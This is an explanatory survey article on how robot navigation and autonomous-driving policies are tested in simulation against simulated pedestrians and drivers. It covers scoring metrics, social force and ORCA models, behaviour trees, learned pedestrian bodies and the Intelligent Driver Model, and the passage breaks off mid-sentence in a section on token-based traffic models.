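# Testing Learned Robot Policies in Simulation Against Simulated Humans

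## What a simulated test with simulated humans consists of

Learned policies control a growing number of the robots that move among people, such as hospital delivery carts, self-driving cars, and arms that work beside someone on an assembly line or help a patient eat or dress. A learned policy is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movement commands, in place of rules written by hand. Before trying a policy near people, developers usually run it in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot would sense and where it would go. They add simulated humans, who can be pedestrians, drivers, co-workers or patients. The developers count how often the robot finishes its task, hits someone or comes uncomfortably close, and they use the counts to compare policies, find faults and judge whether a trial with real people can begin.

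Starting with real people has several disadvantages. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander et al., 2023), a paper on a simulator of homes that robots share with people, lists danger, cost, limited scale and the difficulty of standardised comparison. Only a simulator lets a developer test a changed policy against exactly the same person, with the same speed and the same half-second of hesitation. Real people also change as they get used to a robot. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) cites reports of robots that hit visitors after a good record around their own development teams, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. The guidelines recommend simulation for finding problems and rejecting bad policies early, but not as a replacement for tests in the real world.

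### One meeting at a doorway

A test begins with a scenario, which specifies the place, the positions and goals of everyone in it, and the types of people present. In one of the standard scenarios listed by Francis and colleagues, a delivery robot carrying a parcel across an office meets a person coming the other way through a door too narrow for both. The simulator usually draws the starting conditions at random. In *SocialNav* (2025), for instance, each pedestrian gets a random destination and a walking speed drawn from a truncated normal distribution centred on 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s.

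The simulation then runs in short time steps. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulator called LegNav that advances 0.15 seconds per step, and the doorway example uses its numbers.

Each step begins with simulated sensor readings. The robot carries a lidar, a laser range finder, at ankle height. LegNav traces 216 rays outward to a maximum of 12 m and records where each one meets a wall, an obstacle or one of the two small discs that represent a person's legs. It adds random noise to every distance and corrupts 6% of the rays outright. Other simulators are more realistic. *NavIsaacLab* (2026), for example, renders photorealistic scenes and simulates the physics of pedestrians' whole bodies.

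The policy receives the last three scans, the direction of the goal, and the robot's own speed. It can infer the motion of the legs from the scans. It returns a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|o), where o is the observation and a is an action consisting of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The simulator samples one action from this distribution.

LegNav moves the simulated person with a variant of the social force model, which treats a walker as pulled towards a goal and pushed away from people and obstacles. If the robot also repels the person in the model, the person may slow down or swerve when the robot drives towards the door.

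Last comes the physics. For a two-wheeled robot at position (x, y) with heading θ, a step of length Δt gives

$$x' = x + \frac{v}{\omega}\left[\sin(\theta+\omega\Delta t)-\sin\theta\right], \quad y' = y + \frac{v}{\omega}\left[\cos\theta-\cos(\theta+\omega\Delta t)\right], \quad \theta'=\theta+\omega\Delta t.$$

With v = 0.6 m/s, ω = 0.5 rad/s and an initial heading of zero, the robot moves 9.0 cm forward and 0.3 cm to the left in one step, and turns 4.3 degrees. The simulator then checks whether the robot, a disc of 0.2 m radius, touches one of the person's shoes. If it doesn't, the simulator computes a new scan from the new positions and the cycle repeats until the robot arrives, hits something or uses up its 500 steps (75 seconds).

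A rollout is one run of a scenario from start to end. The same scenario can produce many rollouts, since the policy's actions are partly random and the person's may be too. At the doorway, the robot might wait and let the person through, the two might collide, or both might stop and stay stopped. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this deadlock in simulated door meetings for a robot using ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule built on the assumption that each party will do its share of the avoiding. Robots that had learned from demonstrations waited and then went through.

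### Scoring the rollout

Task success is the simplest score. Each rollout scores 1 if the robot reaches its goal in time and 0 if it does not, and testers average the results. The collision rate measures how often contacts occur. Testers need both scores because a robot that stops beside the door and stays there has no collisions but never reaches its goal.

Some tests distinguish between kinds of collision so that a stationary robot isn't blamed when a person walks into it. Vaglio and colleagues call a collision active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is within 1.5 m, inside the 90-degree sector ahead. Every other contact with a person is passive. In training, the policy loses 50 points for an active collision and 3.5 for a passive one. For cars, *TreeIRL* (2025), a study of a driving planner, counts a collision as at fault if the car could have avoided it by slowing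 down, which roughly means frontal collisions. The two rules can give different results. If a robot moving at full speed clips someone's foot with its side, the sector rule counts the collision as passive, though braking might well have prevented it.

Near misses need a separate measure, usually time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two parties would touch if both kept their current velocity. Suppose the robot approaches the door at 0.6 m/s, the person walks straight toward the robot at 1.0 m/s, and their centres are 3.0 m apart. With a robot radius of 0.2 m and a body radius of 0.4 m, the gap is 2.4 m and closes at 1.6 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.5 s. If the robot stops, the gap closes at 1.0 m/s and the time to collision rises to 2.4 s. If the person then turns aside, their paths no longer meet and it becomes infinite. It is also infinite when the robot and person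 travel side by side, even if they are only a hand's breadth apart.

For that reason, testers also measure intrusion into personal space, as the share of the rollout in which the nearest person is closer than some threshold, often 0.5 m. Interpreting the threshold requires knowing which point on the person the distance is measured to. Vaglio and colleagues model the body as a disc of 0.4 m radius and measure to its centre, so their 0.5 m threshold extends only 10 cm past the body's edge. Francis and colleagues use a personal distance of 1.2 m as an illustration.

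Benchmarks often combine such scores into one. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. nuPlan takes a weighted average of scores for time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), then multiplies it by factors for the most serious failures, including at-fault collisions. A car that gets zero for time to collision and full marks for everything else scores 11/16, or 0.69. A serious at-fault collision reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero. Since an average can hide one very low score, *nuPlan-R* (2025), a later extension, also reports the share of scenarios in which every core component scores above 0.5.

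### Open loop, closed loop and replay

The doorway run is a closed-loop test, because the policy's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the vehicle follows a recorded path regardless of the policy's output, and the tester measures how much the policy's proposed actions differ from the recorded human's. Open-loop tests take little compute, but they cannot show whether small errors would accumulate, because the policy's errors never affect the vehicle's motion.

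Even in a closed-loop test, the simulated humans may not respond to the robot. In log replay, they repeat recorded movements regardless of what the robot does. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trains robots this way, with pedestrians who keep to the paths recovered from video. The advantage of replay is that the movements come from real people. But if a person was recorded walking through an empty doorway and the robot now waits there, the simulated person walks into the robot. *TreeIRL* describes the same problem in driving, where replayed cars run into the back of a test car that is slightly slower than the original.

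A reactive simulated human responds to what the robot does. nuPlan offers reactive cars, which follow a simple formula for keeping distance. Its pedestrians and cyclists still replay recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model well. Reactive simulated humans can still be far from realistic. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) criticise both replay and simple rules for failing to capture how drivers interact.

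### Bystander, partner, standard

In the doorway test, the simulated person is a bystander whom the robot must get past without harming. In other tests, the simulated human is a partner. In one Habitat 3.0 task, a robot and a simulated resident tidy a house together, and success depends as much on the resident's actions as on the robot's.

The simulated human can also be the standard of comparison. Puig and colleagues have the simulated resident do the job alone and then with the robot; if the pair needs half as many steps, the relative efficiency is 200%. In driving, the standard is a reference driver model that represents a careful, competent human driver. If the simulated person is unrealistically quick and skilful, the robot tends to look better when that person is a bystander or partner, but worse when that person is the standard.

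### The number a test estimates

Write p for the distribution from which the tester draws scenarios, h for the model that generates human behaviour, f for the simulator's physics and sensing, and R for the score of a rollout τ. The test estimates the expected score of the policy π,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,h,f\,|\,s)}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

by averaging over however many rollouts the tester can afford. Few rollouts give a rough answer. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) a simulated person crossed the robot's path at a door in ten trials, and the robot retreated correctly in all ten. A robot that failed one such meeting in four would still pass ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). More rollouts shrink this sampling error at little cost.

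They do nothing for the rest. The developer wants J with the real ingredients p\*, h\*, f\* and R\*, where R\* is whatever the people affected actually care about. Swapping the ingredients one at a time splits the remaining error into four differences:

$$\begin{aligned} J(p,h,f,R)-J(p^*,h^*,f^*,R^*) =\; & [J(p,h,f,R)-J(p,h^*,f,R)] && \text{human model}\\ +\; & [J(p,h^*,f,R)-J(p^*,h^*,f,R)] && \text{scenarios}\\ +\; & [J(p^*,h^*,f,R)-J(p^*,h^*,f^*,R)] && \text{physics, sensing}\\ +\; & [J(p^*,h^*,f^*,R)-J(p^*,h^*,f^*,R^*)] && \text{score} \end{aligned}$$

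The intermediate terms cancel, so the identity is exact, although the size of each difference depends on the order of the swaps. The differences can also have opposite signs. If simulated pedestrians give way too readily, which raises the score, and the simulated lidar is too noisy, which lowers it, the two errors may cancel and leave the score accurate by chance.

**Human model.** *AToM* (2025) had ten real participants each negotiate a doorway with a robot for twenty rounds. One participant always crossed first after round 5. Another crossed first in rounds 6 to 11 and began to give way after round 15. A simulated person with a fixed habit could not match the second participant, let alone both. The choice of human model can have a large effect on scores. In *CaRL* (2025), a study of driving policies on nuPlan, a controller that retraces the recorded human drive scores 93.5 out of 100 among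 replayed cars and 80.3 among reactive ones. Part of the drop occurs because the controller cannot adjust when the other cars depart from the recording.

**Scenario distribution.** The distribution p determines which types of people appear in the test, while h determines how each type moves. A robot might succeed in 99% of meetings with people who give way and 60% of meetings with people who do not. If 5% of the simulated people do not give way, the robot scores 97%. In a hospital where 30% do not, it would succeed in only 87% of meetings, so the simulated score would be too high even if every simulated person were perfectly lifelike.

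**Physics and sensing.** A real lidar at ankle height detects a person's shin but misses the shoe, which sticks out 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle, according to Vaglio and colleagues. A simulator that draws people as plain discs leaves out this blind spot, so it can't reproduce cases where the robot runs over someone's toes because the lidar missed the shoe.

**Score.** A robot can reach its destination efficiently and still fail by cutting in front of someone or pushing into their personal space (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*). A score that counts only arrivals misses these failures.

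### Why training makes the human model matter more

Unlike a hand-written rule such as "stop if anything is within a metre", a policy trained in simulation is found by searching for whatever scores highest against the simulated human, h. Among policies that would do equally well in reality, the search favours those whose scores are inflated by errors in h, and a test against the same h will not reveal the inflation.

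A policy can learn to rely on regularities in how simulated pedestrians behave, such as their making room for the robot. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the pedestrians cooperate with the robot on the assumption that it will do the same, and *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) keeps this behavior as its default. To prevent a policy from relying on such cooperation, Vaglio and colleagues make the robot invisible to pedestrians during training, so that it must do all the avoiding, and visible again in the test. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) does the same. The test pedestrians are then more cooperative than the training ones, which may account for part of a good score.

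Policies learn subtler patterns as well. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) trained robots against one model of a pedestrian so that the two would not keep stepping to the same side when they met. The robots learned to signal their intentions to the model through their movements, but nobody had yet validated the model on real pedestrians, who might not understand the signals. *HABIT* (2026) describes a similar problem with recordings of real people working with robot arms. In early recordings, the person always pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the trained policy began to act before the gesture appeared. After the researchers varied the delay, the policy waited up to four minutes for the gesture.

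On nuPlan, policies trained to imitate human driving in replayed traffic tend to score lower when the other cars react, and one drops from 90 to 83. The policy introduced in *CaRL*, which learned by trial and error, avoids most of this drop, scoring 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) describes its policy as "overfitted to the simulated human behaviors". In a real corridor, the robot reached its goals without collisions whether pedestrians reacted to it or ignored it, but it failed when they deliberately blocked its path, which no simulated pedestrian had done.

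## How pedestrians are simulated around a mobile robot

The simplest simulated pedestrians replay recorded walks, while the most elaborate ones plan a path and then move every joint of a simulated body along it. The elaborate ones look much more like people, but they do not always react to a robot more realistically, and their reactions matter more in a safety test than their appearance.

### Replaying recorded walks

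Log replay needs only recorded tracks, which are lists of positions and times. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replays tracks from ETH and UCY, two widely used collections of pedestrian recordings. It uses 33 scenes of up to a minute each, with an average of 44 people and a maximum of 72, and gives a simulated robot a start and a goal in each. If the policy under test needs camera images, the simulator works out each person's heading and speed from the track and draws a walking body to match.

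The pedestrians were recorded with no robot present, so if one of them walks into the simulated robot, the simulator counts a collision and the pedestrian continues along the recorded track. Biswas and colleagues justify this by assuming that the tracks show where people wanted to go, and that a considerate robot should leave them free to go there. Under that assumption, a collision in replay means that a real person would have had to give way. Replay is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a robot disturbs people, but it overstates the danger, because a real person who saw a slow robot ahead would usually step around it.

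The test compared four controllers in 33 scenes. A path planner that ignored people reached its goal without touching anyone in 9 of them, so a robot can pass more than a quarter of this test with no regard for pedestrians, even though the selection left out thinly populated scenes. A controller built on the social force model succeeded in 32 scenes, one built on ORCA in 24, and SA-CADRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), in 18. The comparison is not quite even, because the three controllers that took account of people could change direction instantly, while the path planner had to steer like a real wheeled robot.

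The social force model and ORCA appear here as ways to steer a robot, but simulator developers use them far more often to steer the pedestrians.

### Social forces

Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model in 1995. It treats a walker as a particle with a goal. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, later gave a version for crowds fleeing a room, with constants that make it easy to work through by hand. Divided by the walker's mass, the equation for person i is

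$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0\,\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{v}_i}{\tau} \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} a\,e^{-g_{ij}/B}\,\mathbf{n}_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{W} a\,e^{-g_{iW}/B}\,\mathbf{n}_{iW}.$$

The first term pulls the person's velocity **v** towards the desired velocity, which has speed v⁰ and direction **e**, towards the goal. The constant τ sets how quickly the velocity adjusts, and 0.5 s is a reasonable value. The second term pushes the person away from every other person j, along the direction **n**. This push has strength a when the gap g between the two bodies is zero, and it falls off exponentially as g grows, with decay length B. The third term does the same for walls. For an 80 kg adult and a force constant of 2,000 newtons, a is 25 m/s², and B is 0.08 m. When bodies touch, further forces resist compression and sliding. From everyone's position and velocity, the model gives each person's acceleration,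 which the simulator integrates over short time steps to get the person's path.

The simplest way to add a robot to this crowd is to count it as one more person in the sum. Suppose the robot is driving at 1.0 m/s, and someone who would like to walk at 1.3 m/s is right behind it, moving at the same speed as the robot. (Helbing and colleagues give about 1 m/s as the normal desired speed of people leaving a room, and up to 1.5 m/s for nervous people.) The person's urge to speed up is (1.3 − 1.0)/0.5 = 0.6 m/s². At a gap of 0.3 m, the repulsion from the robot is 25 × e^(−0.3/0.08), or about 0.59 m/s². The two nearly cancel, so the person keeps following at 1.0 m/s with the same gap.

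This is plausible so far, if a little close. But the repulsion halves with every extra 5.5 cm of distance, so at half a metre it is only 0.05 m/s², too weak to change anyone's path noticeably. A robot and a person closing at 1.6 m/s cover that half metre in 0.3 s, so with these constants the simulated person barely reacts until just before contact. The repulsion also depends only on the gap, so it is the same whether the robot is driving towards the person or backing away. Helbing and colleagues listed forces that depend on direction and speed among the refinements worth testing.

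If the robot is parked squarely in the person's path, someone who arrives at 1.3 m/s stops about 6 cm short of it, bounces back, and comes to rest 18 cm away, where the acceleration toward the goal (1.3/0.5 = 2.6 m/s²) equals the repulsion. The person stays there because no force points sideways. Helbing and colleagues avoided this kind of gridlock, which occurs when forces balance exactly, by giving their pedestrians slightly different widths.

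The constants come from measurements of crowds and reproduce the distances people keep at normal speeds and a measured flow of 0.73 people per second through a door one metre wide. Helbing and colleagues found no suitable data for testing the model on escape panics, the subject of their paper. None of the evidence concerns how a single person reacts to a robot, so a tester who adds a robot to the model is guessing that it repels people as another person would. The original model also gives everyone the same constants, apart from body width, so it has no mix of timid and pushy pedestrians unless the tester adds one.

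The model has no map either. A goal on the far side of a wall simply pulls the person against the wall.

### ORCA and the shared burden

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, uses geometry instead of forces. Jur van den Berg and colleagues designed it for groups of agents that all run the same program. Each agent computes a new velocity from its preferred velocity and the position, velocity and size of each nearby agent.

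For each neighbour, the agent first works out which relative velocities would bring the two into contact within some set time, such as five seconds. If their current relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change **u** that would get them out of trouble. It then takes responsibility for half of that change and trusts the neighbour to make the other half. If **v**_A is the agent's present velocity and **n** is the direction of **u**, the agent may choose any new velocity **v** that satisfies

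$$\left(\mathbf{v}-\left(\mathbf{v}_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}\right)\right)\cdot\mathbf{n}\;\ge\;0.$$

Every neighbour adds one such condition. The agent picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that meets them all.

Suppose the robot and person from the doorway example, with radii of 0.2 m and 0.4 m, head straight at each other at 0.6 and 1.0 m/s, with their centres 4 m apart. To just clear each other, their relative velocity has to change by 1.6 × 0.6/4 = 0.24 m/s, almost all of it sideways, and each contributes half, or 0.12 m/s. If the robot makes its half of the change and the person does nothing, their centres are on course to pass 0.3 m apart instead of the required 0.6 m. The robot then has to make up the remaining clearance in later steps, with less room to manoeuvre.

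ORCA guarantees that simulated pedestrians won't collide, but Biswas and colleagues point out that this guarantee assumes everyone uses the same rule.

A robot running a policy other than ORCA might ignore a crowd of ORCA pedestrians and head straight for its goal. A pedestrian in its way makes half the correction needed to avoid a collision in the first step, half of what is left in the next, and so on. Within a handful of steps, a fraction of a second, the pedestrian has done nearly all of the avoiding. The robot gets a clean safety record without having avoided anybody. Some real people would also have stepped aside, but the participant in the *AToM* doorway trials who always went first would not have.

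SocNavBench gives some idea of how ORCA performs when pedestrians don't cooperate. Recorded people never yield, so Biswas and colleagues set the pedestrians' share of the avoidance to zero and the robot's to one. The ORCA robot still touched someone in 8 of the 33 scenes and ran out of time in another. It was also slow, averaging 22 seconds per run against 16 for the social-force controller. Part of the trouble was presumably that ORCA extrapolates each person's current velocity, and people in a crowd keep changing theirs.

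SA-CADRL, whose training treats avoidance as a cooperative problem, touched people in 14 scenes. This is consistent with the policy having learned to rely on people to help avoid collisions. But it could process only the three nearest people, and the scenes averaged 44, which may explain the contacts just as well.

Biswas and colleagues object to synthetic pedestrians in general because testing with them means assuming that people move the way a navigation algorithm does, whether that algorithm is the robot's own or a different one.

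### Pedestrians who do not make way

Testers can make the pedestrians in either model ignore the robot while still avoiding one another and the walls. In a social force simulator, they leave the robot out of the sum of forces on each pedestrian. In ORCA, they set the pedestrians' share of responsibility for avoiding the robot to zero. Vaglio and colleagues use this setting only for training, but it also makes a stricter test. Replay is strict in the same way, because recorded pedestrians don't react to the robot either. Unlike replay, simulation lets testers generate as many crowds as they need, at any density, or mix a few people who ignore the robot into a crowd that makes way for it.

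The stricter test produces some failures that no policy could prevent. A person walking at 1.0 m/s can run into the back of a robot whose top speed is 0.6 m/s, and if people approach from several sides at once, there may be no safe direction left. The tester therefore needs a rule for assigning blame, such as the distinction between active and passive collisions. A robot trained under the same conditions learns not to rely on people to avoid it, so it may keep far away from them. In a dense crowd it may then find no acceptable path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

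Pedestrians who notice the robot can be harder for it to handle than oblivious ones. They may chase it, stand in front of it to see what it does, or change their minds because of it. To produce this behaviour, a simulator needs pedestrians with some kind of plan.

### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees, which came to robotics from video games, determine what a simulated person is trying to do, while the social force model calculates how the person walks. A tree is a small program made of conditions and actions, and the simulator runs it from the top many times a second. Some branches carry out their steps in order, and others try one option after another until one succeeds. The tree for a curious hospital visitor might first check whether a robot is in view and within two metres. If so, the visitor stops and faces it for five seconds. Otherwise, the visitor carries on to the lift.

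*HuNavSim* (2023), an open-source simulator, gives each pedestrian a tree of this kind, including different reactions to the robot's presence. Its successor, HuNavSim 2.0 (2025), works with several common robot simulators. The trees give a tester control, since the visitor who blocks the corridor does so in every run and the tree shows exactly why. But somebody has to write each tree, and the simulated people will only react in ways the writer thought of. The trees also inherit the weaknesses of the model underneath. *GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) reports that HuNavSim 2.0 gives the social force model a distant goal with no points in between, so people try to walk to it in a straight line regardless of the building's layout.

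GROVE builds on HuNavSim 2.0 and tries to remove both the manual work and the straight lines. It takes a sentence or two of ordinary English and a structured description of the building. One test prompt describes a hospital in which seven people line up at the reception room and five more wait to enter the pharmacy. A small language model selects the relevant rooms. The system then looks up descriptions of the behaviour-tree components likely to be useful, and a stronger language model assembles those components into trees. In preliminary tests, the model invented components more often when it received the whole catalogue than when it received only the relevant ones.

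A conventional path planner goes through the finished trees, finds a route around the walls between each pair of successive goals, and adds the corners of the route as waypoints. When Nguyen and colleagues left this step out, the simulated people often hit the walls. Social forces then steer people around one another and the robot over the last metre or so.

Three presets adjust the process. The queue preset adds a ready-made subtree that keeps people in order and spaces them out. The emergency preset turns off conversation and wandering, puts people into groups, and sends every group to a single exit along a shared velocity field. This scales to large crowds, but it also means that no simulated person turns back to look for a colleague.

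Most of the evidence that GROVE produces realistic people is qualitative. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the paths and compared them with those of two earlier systems, Text-Crowd and TRACE, which they had reimplemented. They also asked GPT-5 to rate screenshots of the simulations from 0 to 10. In the queuing preset, GROVE scored 6.9 for matching the prompt, and the better of the other two systems scored 2.8. Its lead in plausibility was much smaller, at 7.4 against 7.2. In the emergency preset, its people were rated no more realistic than Text-Crowd's (4.8 against 4.9). Each preset had three scenarios, so the small differences mean little.

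A screenshot can show that people are standing in a queue, but not how they move or how they respond when a robot cuts through the queue. Nguyen and colleagues justify using a language model's scores by citing earlier work in which such scores agreed well with human judgement, but that work was about computer-generated rooms, not people in motion. To show how the simulated people react to the robot, they offer a plot in which people near the pharmacy adjust their positions as the robot approaches and keep their place in line. The behaviour looks reasonable, but they did not compare it with that of real people.

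### Learned paths and physical bodies

*NavIsaacLab* simulates pedestrians with a model trained on recordings of people. As in GROVE, an ordinary path planner supplies waypoints. A diffusion model, which is a neural network trained to remove noise, then fills in the details. It takes in the person's recent track, the recent tracks of everyone nearby and a map of the obstacles. Starting from a random scribble, it removes noise step by step until it has a path that the person might take over the next five seconds. Because each scribble is different, the same situation can lead to different paths. Social forces and ORCA provide this variation only if the tester adds randomness. Developers of driving simulators use related models for traffic.

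A second network moves the simulated person's body, which has 24 joints and can trip. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for staying on the planned path and another from a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a movement resembles motion capture of real people. The path reward includes terms that discourage wasted energy and walking backwards. The motion capture consists of 2,848 clips of walking, running, turning and sidestepping from AMASS, a large collection of such recordings.

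To see what the diffusion model adds, the developers replaced it with a social force model and kept the body controller the same. They ran both versions in eight scenes with 3 to 15 people, for 200 seconds per scene.

| Outcome for the simulated pedestrians | Path from diffusion model | Path from social forces |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 88.67% | 74.24% |
| Fall | 1.12% | 4.99% |
| Collision with walls or objects | 2.40% | 3.74% |
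| Collision with another agent | 7.81% | 17.17% |
| Mean distance from planned path | 0.153 m | 0.189 m |

The first row shows how often the simulated pedestrians, not the robot, reached their destinations. The diffusion model gives the body smoother paths to follow, so the pedestrians fall less and bump into each other less. Even so, about one in thirteen attempts ended in a collision with another agent, far more often than real people collide in a building.

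The body controller also has limits. It successfully reproduced 64.6% of the recorded movement clips. A clip counted as a failure if, at any moment, the parts of the simulated body were on average more than half a metre from their recorded positions. The developers report problems with difficult transitions and rare movements. These could easily be the movements that matter when testing a robot, such as a sudden stop or a jump to the side, though the overall figure does not show which clips failed.

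The developers also measured how closely the range of body poses matches that of real people, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is small when two collections of data are alike. The learned pedestrians scored 0.327, much better than the 0.771 of the stock animation that comes with the underlying simulator, but still far from the 0.023 of real recordings. The comparison favors the learned pedestrians, because the reference data come from AMASS, the same collection that supplied the controller's training clips.

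More realistic simulated bodies help a robot that uses cameras. Real people can turn their shoulders just before they change direction, and a policy can learn to use that cue only if simulated people do the same. *NavIsaacLab* includes a policy that uses this cue by estimating the orientation of each person's body from camera images.

But these figures all measure how smooth or natural the movement is. None compares a simulated person's reaction to a robot with a real person's, so the pedestrians could move naturally and still give way to the robot far too readily, or not readily enough. Also, if a robot cuts in halfway through a five-second plan, the simulated person can't choose a new path until the model makes its next plan.

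Simulating the physical bodies also takes a lot of computation. On a high-end graphics card, with no robot in the scene, the simulator computed about 175 pedestrian steps per second for 64 people, or fewer than three per person. Social forces need only a few lines of arithmetic per pair of people, which is a good reason to keep using them for tests that need a hundred thousand rollouts.

### Appearance without reaction, and the reverse

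How a pedestrian looks and how it reacts are separate design choices, and two recent platforms made opposite ones. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform whose pedestrians use HuNavSim or another social force model, so they can respond to the robot. A tester can fill a hospital, office or warehouse with them and ask for unusual events, such as children in the warehouse or people who run towards the robot, play with it or block its way. The pedestrians' bodies are less advanced, since they play existing animations and adding a new movement takes someone skilled in 3D modelling. Twenty people tried the platform, but they were asked how easy it was to use, not whether the pedestrians behaved like people.

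Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SONG*, put the effort into appearance. Their platform has 1,000 photorealistic indoor scenes and 500 lifelike human figures. A language model reads a map of each scene and proposes errands, such as walking from reception to a workstation. A planner works out paths on which the pedestrians avoid one another, and a motion generator produces a body movement for each path. All of this happens before the robot enters. During the test, the pedestrians follow their prescribed paths whatever the robot does. The robot is as invisible to them as it is to the people in SocNavBench, and here the paths do not even come from real people. (*SocialNav* introduces a test with a confusingly similar name, SocNav Bench, which also has photorealistic scenes and places digital people in them at random.)

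In SONG, none of four published navigation policies reached its goal in more than 22% of the easy scenarios or 3% of the hard ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that navigating among people by camera is far from solved. The pedestrians account for only part of the failures. When they removed the pedestrians, the best policy still failed 59% of the time, mostly by running into walls and furniture.

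Five people also steered the simulated robot with a keyboard, using only the view from its camera. They succeeded in 95.5% of the easy scenarios and 80% of the hard ones. In the hard scenarios, 18.5% of the runs ended because the robot and a pedestrian touched, which accounts for nearly all of the failures. Such contacts are hard to avoid under the simulation's rules. The robot's top speed is 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrians walk at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s and never give way. A single touch fails the run, even if the pedestrian came from behind, outside the camera's view.

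## How drivers are simulated around an autonomous vehicle

Drivers are easier to simulate than pedestrians in one respect. A car mostly stays in its lane, so a formula for its speed alone can reproduce much of its driver's behavior. Developers can also learn from large collections of recorded driving. Traffic agents, the simulated humans who drive the other cars, range from a formula with six parameters to neural networks. Some of these networks are trained on weeks of real traffic, and others on decades of simulated traffic and almost no human driving.

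### A formula for following

The reactive cars in nuPlan use the Intelligent Driver Model, with which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, reproduced traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a driver's acceleration from the car's speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the rate Δv at which the gap is closing:

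$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the driver accelerates at up to a, easing off near the desired speed v₀. In traffic, the driver brakes when the actual gap falls below the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance covered at the current speed during the time headway T, and an extra margin if the driver is catching up with the car ahead. The constant b is a comfortable braking rate. Treiber and colleagues use v₀ = 120 km/h, T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s² and b = 1.67 m/s². The example below assumes s₀ = 2 m.

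Suppose a simulated driver follows the autonomous vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The formula gives zero acceleration at a gap of 36.4 m, so the driver settles there. If the autonomous vehicle suddenly slows to 15 m/s, the driver's desired gap grows from 34 m to 79 m and the driver brakes at 2.8 m/s². The driver brakes less as the two speeds converge and settles about 26.5 m behind.

This is sensible driving, but the response is instantaneous. Treiber and colleagues put human reaction delays at around one second. In that second the gap would shrink by 5 m, and the same formula would then call for braking at 4.0 m/s². The simulated driver also measures the gap and the closing speed without error, so it never misjudges either. (*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) cites later work by Treiber and Helbing on models with delays and inaccuracies.)

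A worse problem is that the simulated driver brakes far too hard when a vehicle cuts in. If the autonomous vehicle changes lanes and lands 10 m ahead of the driver, with both travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives a deceleration of 7.8 m/s². That is close to an emergency stop, although the gap isn't closing and most people would just ease off. If the vehicle lands 5 m ahead and is 10 m/s slower, the driver has to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid contact, which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The formula gives more than 450 m/s², or 46 times the acceleration of gravity. Treiber and colleagues wanted drivers to overreact in emergencies because this makes their model free of collisions. In a test of an autonomous vehicle, though, the overreaction prevents crashes that the policy's dangerous lane changes would otherwise cause, unless the simulator limits braking to what a car can do.

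The model covers only one lane. A simulated driver doesn't react to a car in the next lane until that car has moved over, so two cars can't negotiate a merge. Simulators either add a separate rule for changing lanes, such as the MOBIL model that Rahmani and colleagues mention, or fix each car's path in advance and use the model only to control its speed.

The evidence for the model is good, but it concerns traffic as a whole. Treiber and colleagues drew on about 100 recorded traffic breakdowns. They simulated stretches of road up to 13 km long with identical drivers, using only measurements from the two ends and varying only the time headway T, and got the right kinds of jam in between. That is enough for traffic engineering, but it gives little assurance about how an individual driver reacts to an autonomous vehicle.

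### Driving as a language

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) borrows the method of large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). It cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and uses a clustering algorithm to reduce these to a fixed vocabulary of template movements. For example, one token might represent moving seven metres straight ahead and another moving four metres while curving left. It processes roads similarly, in pieces of at most five metres.

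For each vehicle, the network takes in the vehicle's own past tokens, the road pieces nearby and the tokens of other road users within 50 m. It returns a probability for every movement in the vocabulary. The simulator draws one movement per vehicle, moves everybody, and repeats. The probability of a whole future S, given the starting state S₀ and the map C, is then

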